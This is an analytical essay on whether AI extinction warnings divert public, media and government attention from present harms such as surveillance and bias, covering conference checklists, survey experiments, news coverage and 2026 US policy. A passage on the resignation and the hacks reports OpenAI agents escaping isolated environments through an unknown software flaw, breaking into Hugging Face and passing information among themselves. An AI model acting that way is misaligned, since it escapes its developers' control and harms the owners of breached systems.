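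In the older study, 24% of the highly cited papers from 2008 and 2009 had an author from a company, compared with 55% ten years later. If funding counts as well as employment, 79% of the later papers had ties to a company and 81% had ties to a university. Many papers therefore had both, so it is difficult to say how much of the field's influence or harm is academic.

### Impact statements and checklists

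In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a "broader impact" section in every paper, covering both good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found a real attempt at one in about 90% of them. These papers are not directly comparable with the earlier group, in which 98% said nothing about impact, but the difference is large. It suggests that many researchers had left impact out mainly because nobody expected them to discuss it.

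Most statements said little. They averaged 169 words, and the shortest were just "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Opting out was often reasonable, since the organisers had told theorists they could. Purely academic teams opted out slightly more often than purely industrial ones, 11% against 7%, but the industrial figure rests on only eight papers.

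Computer vision papers, whose links to surveillance are well documented, had statements averaging 166 words. Language processing papers averaged 223 words, excluding the longest statement of all, which ran to 4,337 words and came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers had clearly thought about the risks, but their statement didn't commit the company to anything. OpenAI went on to sell access to GPT-3 and build much more powerful models.

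*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) closely examines a sample of the same statements. The researchers who wrote them discussed bias, privacy, labour and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce the damage. At least some AI researchers could therefore name present harms, including several that critics accuse them of overlooking.

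NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist, which is still in force in 2026. The template, which appears at the end of *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about email agents, warns that organisers will reject any paper without a checklist before review, but adds that answering "no" or "N/A" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) responds to the question about social impact with a fair summary of its contents, "a deep benchmark analysis uncovering trends in model selection strategies and dataset regimes", which doesn't answer the question.

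Conferences also have ethics reviewers, who mostly see papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged. NeurIPS (2026) stresses in its call for volunteers that the process is not punitive and that only the main committee decides which papers to accept. It rarely rejects papers for gross ethical violations, and has invited their authors to revise and resubmit. CVPR and ECCV also expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

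A few conference rules limit the research. NeurIPS refuses papers whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and forbids the use of surveillance to predict race, gender or sexuality. ICML is more permissive but wants papers on applications such as weapons to include a thoughtful discussion of the risks. The NeurIPS rule on weapons would not stop a paper on tracking vehicles in aerial footage, even if an army later used the method to choose targets, because the author could truthfully name another primary goal.

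CVPR's guidelines have a similar gap. They advise authors to replace a harmful application that is incidental to a paper, while still noting the possible misuse, and give the extreme example of classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. This avoids endorsing ethnicity classification, but anyone with labelled photographs of people could still use the method to classify ethnicity.

The most recent evidence on how researchers fill in these forms comes from *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), which studied the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major language processing conference. Jinnath and Zhao concluded that 53% of authors had dismissed the potential risks of their work. About one in six authors who answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed risks gave no explanation. Across all the questions, 44.9% of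 the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than ten words.

Jinnath and Zhao call these short answers poor or made in bad faith, which is too harsh in some cases. "Not applicable to our work" is a good answer if it is true, and a "no" means that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not that its authors think there are none. But the 53% may also make the field look better than it is. Some authors who answered "yes" pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical problems, and the conference accepted all these papers anyway.

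Checklists may even make the problem worse. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of research on AI-generated music, reports that researchers often omit ethics statements or write them without engaging with the consequences of their work. The paper attributes this to long checklists, which it says teach researchers that ethics is bureaucracy. It recommends that conferences require a full page on ethics instead, but when NeurIPS tried a similar requirement in 2020, the statements averaged seven sentences.

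### How much responsibility do academics bear?

According to CVPR's guidelines, most papers present general methods, and real-world effects often come from the accumulated progress of many papers, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. This is true, and a good defence of the individual researcher, but it can't be a complete excuse. If it were, thousands of people could build a surveillance industry together and none of them would be responsible for it.

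It seems fairer to judge researchers by how easily they could have foreseen a use and how much they could have done about it. Someone who finds a faster way to train neural networks helps hospitals, advertisers and armies, and has little control over any of them. Someone who develops re-identification software knows that it will track people, and could choose other data, describe the likely misuse plainly, or work on something else. Birhane suggests that computer vision researchers could refuse surveillance projects as conscientious objectors, or protest against them together. A researcher who does none of this bears some responsibility for a wrongful arrest, but far less than the police officers who relied on the match.

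Academia's share of responsibility also depends on the harm. University researchers wrote much of the work behind surveillance patents, and more than nine in ten NeurIPS papers in 2020 had at least one academic author. But companies build the leading chatbots and decide how to train, test and sell them, so they are more directly responsible when a chatbot deceives someone or its data workers are badly paid. Jecker and colleagues, whose complaint is mainly about industry leaders, also count AI-generated child sexual abuse material and the displacement of creative work among today's harms, according to the University of Washington.

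War is perhaps the gravest present harm and one of the hardest to trace to a university. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites Yuval Abraham's reporting that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. The army used another system to detect when the targets had gone home, often to their families, so that it could bomb them there. The article blames the people who gave the orders and doesn't connect either system to academic research. The systems' developers probably used published methods, but that is a weak reason to blame academic research, because developers of spam filters use published methods too.

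Some of the people who signed the extinction warnings are closer to these harms than others. Hinton and Bengio helped develop the neural networks that nearly all modern AI depends on. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students showed that such a network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier methods. This work contributed to modern face recognition, and just as much to software that finds tumours in medical scans. The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse are much further from these harms, and most have probably never published anything useful to a surveillance company.

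The evidence so far supports a charge against computer vision as a field, but it doesn't show that the scientists who warn of extinction contributed more to surveillance than their colleagues who didn't sign. The published rankings cover only institutions and countries, and a signatory who works at MIT may never have studied images. To find out, someone would have to compare the names on the papers behind surveillance patents with the lists of signatories.

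## Do extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms?

Critics could be right about AI researchers' failings and still be wrong that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms. The diversion critique is about the warnings' effect on everyone else, including whether hearing them makes people care less about wrongful arrests or biased hiring. Researchers can test this directly in experiments with the general public.

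### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

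Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

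In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They called this measure capability, but later thought it mixed likelihood with significance, since someone might rate a harm low because it seemed improbable or because it seemed trivial. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three measures.

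People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. Without this difference, the other results would mean little, because participants might simply have ignored the headlines. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
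|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. By that standard, about one in 20 tests will look significant even when there is no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they could have expected three or four significant results even if none of the effects were real. The adjusted P values are higher to allow for this.

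Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only one clearly significant after adjustment is an increase. After reading about extinction, people in Study 1 also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is awkward because it is the effect a critic would predict. Someone who has just read that AI may kill everybody could well feel that a biased hiring program matters less. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual cutoff, but that cutoff is a convention, and missing it doesn't prove there was no effect.

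Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the fall in perceived impact, because the same measure rose slightly there. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 would be hard to reconcile with it. The simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The studies differed, since half the people in Study 2 were British and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each type instead of all of them. A small negative effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

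Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely, which makes sense because some are already happening. However, a person can think extinction is unlikely and still worry about it a great deal. Participants also gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact, which is strange if they took extinction literally.

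### What the experiments leave out

The experiments tested how five headlines affected the answers people gave in the same survey. Someone who reads about extinction every week for a year might react differently. Many participants had probably already heard such warnings by 2024, so the control group does not represent a public that had never heard them.

A bigger problem is that the experiments didn't test whether extinction warnings displace coverage of present harms. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest based on face recognition, and readers then never learn about the arrest. In the experiments, the control group read nothing, so the warnings didn't take the place of any other story. The researchers then asked everyone about present harms, which reminded participants of harms they might not otherwise have thought about that day.

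Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the studies, including how people ranked the risks and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI. Those two come closer to measuring priorities and action, but the published test of distraction relies on capability, likelihood and impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, and the experiments support this more cautious claim.

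Newer research has not filled the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, taken before and after they heard about extinction risk. The survey measured how likely they thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority they would give to reducing it. It did not cover their views on discrimination or surveillance, so it can show whether a talk persuades people but not whether it diverts their attention from present harms. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

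### Are worry and attention limited?

Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change for years. Their "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so a new threat leaves less worry for old ones. An early piece of evidence came from California, where, when a county's unemployment rose, its residents became less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue (Grist, 2010).

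But a question that allows only one answer forces people to choose between concerns. Someone who loses a job and switches their answer from "the environment" to "the economy" may be just as worried about the climate as before.

The pandemic provided a better test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares survey answers from the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, they thought climate change was as serious as before. Their average rating of its seriousness for their own family, the fourth measure, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33% chose COVID-19.

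Attention to climate change did fall, however. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, cites some evidence that worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry hypothesis mixed.

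This research supports the critics more than the headline experiments do, because the argument in the Noema essay was that people have limited attention, not that they have limited worry. If so, extinction warnings could lead people to read and talk less about surveillance even if they stay just as worried about it.

The comparison with the pandemic is imperfect, however. COVID-19 changed almost everybody's daily life, which no open letter has done. AI extinction and AI discrimination are also more closely related than a virus and climate change. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* describes a rival theory, affect generalization, which holds that worry about one threat spreads to related ones. That would fit Study 1, in which extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of present harms too.

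People might eventually worry less about a harm if it disappears from the news for long enough. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Risks that people weren't attending to seemed less dangerous.

Concern about climate change shows little sign of being displaced by other threats, but Evensen and colleagues suggest that years of familiarity may have made it a permanent worry for many people. The exploitation of data workers has never had comparable coverage, so the public could forget it much more easily.

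### High concern and low salience

When asked, people say they are very worried about AI (high concern), but they rank it very low compared with other issues (very low salience).

In a mid-September 2026 poll for Politico, 63% of 2,064 American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). That includes 17% who believed it would almost certainly do so, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Yet in Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI, or advances in computers and technology generally, as the country's most important problem.

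Hoes and Gilardi's three main measures are closer to concern than to salience. Politicians have more reason to act on an issue that could decide someone's vote than on one that people call worrying only when a pollster asks about it. A warning could therefore make action on biased hiring less likely without reducing concern about it.

AI's low salience is also a problem for the critique, though. If only one American in 200 ranks AI as the top issue, extinction warnings could hardly have displaced AI's present harms as a top public concern. The warnings would have to compete mainly with inflation, immigration and health care.

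Some worries about AI also grew while the warnings multiplied. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports Pew surveys in which the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 63% to 73% among people under 30. After Coxon's warning from Anthropic had been in the news for ten days, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found Americans concerned that AI might take jobs.

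Opposition to data centres grew even faster, and people acted on it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and a survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity bills. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats this opposition and the fear of extinction as separate forms of hostility to AI. Years of extinction warnings at least did not make people indifferent to data centres near their homes.

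These trends are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings have made people stop caring about everything else, but they can't show what would have happened without the warnings. Jobs and electricity bills also affect a large part of the population, whereas wrongful arrests and badly paid data work affect fewer people, with less political power. We can't infer from a rise in worry about jobs that anyone is thinking about those less widespread harms.

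### Searches and followers in 2023

In late 2023 a researcher in AI governance looked in Google search data for signs that extinction warnings had diverted attention from present harms. The analysis covered people and organisations in AI ethics, such as Gebru, Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and topics such as algorithmic bias and copyright. The researcher openly leaned towards the existential-risk side and considered each piece of evidence weak by itself.

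Searches for extinction risk and for algorithmic bias may rise together because more people are interested in AI. The researcher therefore used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects both, and interest in extinction may also affect interest in algorithmic bias. The model makes the strong assumption that the remaining influences on each are independent. A Senate hearing at which one witness talks about extinction and another about bias could lead people to look up both, and the model would wrongly count the extra searches for bias as an effect of interest in extinction.

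For most of the 14 search terms, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction appeared to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 standard deviations and for Bender by 0.4. It appeared to reduce searches for copyright by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is modest, about enough to move a term from its median level of interest to its 62nd percentile.

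Two of the clearer results go against the diversion critique and two support it. Searches for "copyright" are a poor test, because most people who make them are probably not thinking about AI. The fall in searches for "AI ethics" is small but harder to dismiss.

The rise for Bender may not be very good news for people who care about present harms either. She was one of the pause letter's best-known opponents, so people may have looked her up because of the quarrel and learned nothing about data workers. The same goes for the finding that prominent AI ethics advocates gained followers on X faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023, since attention to critics of the warnings is partly attention to the warnings themselves. It does at least give those critics an audience, and DAIR used its reply to the pause letter to talk about exploited workers.

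### What newspapers covered

News coverage measures attention more directly than surveys do. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

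About half of the articles (50.6%) covered risks to society, mostly economic harm and political deception, and about a third (32.9%) covered legal risks and risks to people's rights. Even in the period when the pause letter and the CAIS statement came out, discrimination alone appeared in 13.0% of articles, almost twice the share that covered existential risks (7.24%).

GPT-4o was not very accurate at this. It scored 0.60 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy, even though Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases. They also couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls. The true figure for extinction could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be near half. Jecker and colleagues' complaint about a monopoly on the conversation doesn't fit the subjects that newspapers covered in those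 years, though it might still fit the people those newspapers quoted.

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They found that a fifth of American articles on AI's harms covered discrimination or toxic content. Another fifth covered failures and limits of AI safety. On that topic, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction.

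The share of stories about discrimination and toxic content was highest in right-leaning outlets, at 36.1%, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones. If extinction stories pushed out stories about discrimination, the share in right-leaning outlets should have been lower. But many of their stories were about chatbots being biased against conservatives, which is not the kind of discrimination Gebru has in mind. Left-leaning outlets, by contrast, reported on Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant because face recognition software had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

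Both studies give totals for the whole period, so they don't show whether the share for discrimination fell after May 2023. They also end almost two years before extinction got its biggest burst of coverage.

### The resignation and the hacks

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A day later the post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

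By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Outside investigators later found, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), that over several months more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exploited at least one unknown software flaw to escape their isolated environments. The agents had then found ways to communicate, taken on different roles and passed information to later agents.

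Some sceptics of extinction risk see the contrast in coverage between these two stories as a sign of what is wrong with the media. The hacks were real and well documented but got few headlines, while a junior researcher's prediction was reported around the world. The sceptics also say the hacks got little coverage because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

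The contrast is good evidence that extinction makes a more gripping story than a security failure. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, says Coxon's post spread partly because fear sells. But the contrast is much weaker evidence that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms. Most newspapers had passed over the hacks before Coxon posted anything, so his warning can't be the reason they did.

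If anything, Coxon's resignation led reporters to cover the hacks again. NPR described them at length in its report on Coxon and suggested that they may have made his concerns more salient. Hall (2026) used the resignation to report security experts' view that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as having "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments that had not caught the world's attention by themselves. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot.

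Insiders' warnings of danger do not reliably go viral either. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike's post got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that the world was in peril got about a million.

Lichtenberg thinks the backlash against data centres had prepared the public for the extinction warning by September. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and a small accident of timing can start it. On this account, anger about a local, present problem helped the extinction warning spread, which is roughly the reverse of what the diversion critique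 predicts.

Critics can fairly reply that the hacks are a special case. AI agents escaping their developers' control is the present harm closest to the extinction argument, so a reporter writing about Coxon had an obvious reason to mention it but no particular reason to mention Porcha Woodruff. To find out whether harms like hers lost coverage, someone would have to count the stories about them in the weeks before and after 8 September, and allow for other news.

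Ball complains that journalists defer to the people who make the technology, and gives an example from that week. On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton, who said it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of extinction above 10%. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." A tougher interviewer might have asked how anyone arrives at such a number. That would have improved the discussion of extinction, but it wouldn't have given more airtime to people AI has already harmed.

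## Have the warnings changed what governments do, and who gains?

Public opinion and news coverage matter to the diversion critique partly because they influence people who have power over AI companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi tested ordinary readers, so their results do not show whether extinction warnings change what regulators and legislators work on.

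Governments have acted on AI many times since 2023. Whether each action supports the critique depends on what the government would have done if nobody had warned of extinction, which usually has to be partly guessed.

### An executive order and a summit

President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, five months after the CAIS statement. It dealt with bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses as well as new standards for safety and security, which suggests that extinction had not pushed everything else off the agenda. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Other people who work on present harms said that it would be hard to enforce, or that it dealt too much with how organisations use AI and too little with data and development, but they didn't generally complain that it left present harms out.

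The warnings may have helped bring about the order, but ChatGPT probably did more. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose significantly, and by the second survey most Republican officials favoured it. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and many analysts credit the chatbot with the surge in regulation that followed.

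The second survey also began seven weeks after the pause letter and was still under way when CAIS published its statement, so the warnings could have contributed. But the officials surveyed weren't thinking only about extinction, since most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and within days signed another that prioritized deregulation and innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). This was a loss both for people worried about bias and for people worried about extinction, and neither group had caused it.

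The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better case for the critics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper sceptical of one main argument for extinction risk, cites the summit as an example of how far such concerns have reached into policy. Three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, while the fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

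The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, which they thought countries could handle better through their own laws and existing international processes. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to climate summits, which prioritise global warming over local air pollution. The comparison is only partly convincing, because present harms also cross borders. A company can sell the same face recognition software to police forces in many countries and hire its data workers in others.

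However, Britain would probably not have held this summit without the alarm about extreme risks, and then there would have been no roundtable on fairness, rather than one out of four. The summit diverted attention from present harms only if it replaced something that would have addressed them better, for example if officials put aside work on discrimination to prepare for it. The agenda can't show whether they did.

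### What legislators passed

Legislators also have limited time, but they too became much busier with AI. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 that year and enacted 14. States passed laws on harms that are present or nearly so. Three passed laws on AI in law enforcement, six limited its use in profiling people, and three dealt with AI-generated content in political advertising.

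California's legislation in 2024 provides a more direct test of the critique. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at extreme risks from the biggest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and instead signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he said SB 1047 could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

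AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on extreme AI risks by October: California, New York and Illinois. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at companies with the most powerful models. The warnings probably changed what these states did, because it is hard to imagine the laws passing without years of argument about catastrophe.

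Three laws are a small share of the total, though. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026, along with dozens on data centres. The 2026 figure is slightly below the 121 AI laws passed by the same date in 2025, and fewer states were passing them. A count is only a rough measure of what legislators cared about, because it gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that bans a product.

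The subjects are more informative. Babwah Brennen found that states had moved towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) counts laws more narrowly but describes a similar pattern. States required chatbots to respond properly when users talk about harming themselves, restricted the use of AI in health insurance decisions, and banned AI therapy chatbots. The coalition campaigns to protect children and consumers, so it had reason to emphasise these laws. But Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) also found nearly 100 state bills specifically on chatbots that year.

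Legislators weakened some other protections against present harms. In 2024 Colorado passed the first general state law on AI, which included a ban on algorithmic discrimination. According to *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026), legislators later removed that ban, along with companies' duty of care and the requirement to assess the impact of their systems. More than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law. MacCleery's article is an opinion piece, but National Law Review also reports that Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, and that its governor had worried from the start about innovation. Texas began with a similar draft and passed a more limited law.

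Someone turned down for a job because of a biased program therefore has weaker protection in Colorado than the 2024 law promised. This is a political defeat for the people who study present harms, but extinction warnings are an unlikely cause. Neither account mentions them. The people who wanted the law weakened argued that it would hold back innovation, and they could have made that argument without any warnings about extinction.

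The federal government also influenced which harms states dealt with. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", but told them to leave alone areas including child safety and data centre infrastructure. Babwah Brennen thinks this influenced what states passed in 2026. That would explain, without reference to the extinction debate, why legislators did more about chatbots and children than about hiring.

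California also passed a law that bears on the DAIR authors' complaint that talk of powerful AI minds lets builders avoid blame. Since January 2026, a company sued there over harm caused by AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature may have seen the same danger as DAIR, but years of talk about autonomous machines did not stop it from making the people who develop and use them answerable.

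### Before and after September 2026

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, the US government was already dealing with both kinds of risk. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks. The same month, two members of Congress published a draft law on frontier models, which Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes as a national version of the approach several states were taking.

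States had also started suing over harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases aided suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

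The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the inquiry had begun in the summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Main concern | Legal force |
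|---|---|---|---|
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's newest models | National security | Binding, but lifted within weeks |
| June | Draft federal law on frontier models | Risks from the most powerful models | None unless Congress passes it |
| June | Florida's suit against OpenAI | Harm to users | A court can impose penalties |
| Summer | FTC inquiry | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | Companies must answer subpoenas |
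| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, loss of control | Voluntary |
| 14 October | Eight more states' suits against OpenAI | Harm to users | A court can impose penalties |

The September surge in attention can't have caused anything that happened before it. The eight states sued afterwards, but lawsuits like these usually take months to prepare, and Florida had already set an example. Officials kept pursuing companies over harm to users while extinction was getting more attention than ever. If the warnings had been shielding companies, the effect would likely have been visible in October.

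The alarm very probably did help to produce the accord, which came three weeks after Coxon's resignation. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed it at the White House. The companies promised internal controls on their most powerful models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the promises about models breaking into other systems followed a series of such incidents at three of the signatories, so those incidents were probably also a cause.

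Infosecurity Magazine's description of the accord includes nothing about discrimination, surveillance or data workers. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies each agreed to form a safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

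The accord fits the critics' story better than anything else governments have done. After people warned of catastrophe, the companies responsible got a ceremony and promised to supervise themselves. But it is less clear what the accord replaced. In March, well before the surge, the White House had already urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and protect developers from liability. Without the warnings, this administration would more likely have offered no accord than a strict law on extinction or bias. The accord could still do harm if Congress treats it as a reason to drop the draft law, but it is too early to tell whether Congress will.

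Trump also ordered federal agencies on the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition didn't change. The government's official term now covers even a program that wrongly rejects somebody's benefit claim. Gebru complains that companies market faulty products as superintelligent, and the order is a clear example of the government doing the same.

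### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

In a Democracy Now! interview two days after the accord, Gebru accused executives of regulatory capture, saying they use fear of AI to win self-regulation in place of legal liability.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, made a more detailed case that week in *Slippery slop*. She wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had frightened Washington with apocalyptic warnings and then proposed that AI companies police themselves, with an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. Khan pointed out that companies are already liable for defective products, negligence and deceptive practices, though executives talk as if there were no law on AI. She compared their proposals to Meta's attempts at self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks were meant to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed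 evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

The antitrust exemption is consistent with both theories of the companies' motives. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown is an agreement of that kind. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down might need an exemption, and so would companies that wanted a cartel. A better test is whether they also accept outside supervision that they can't control.

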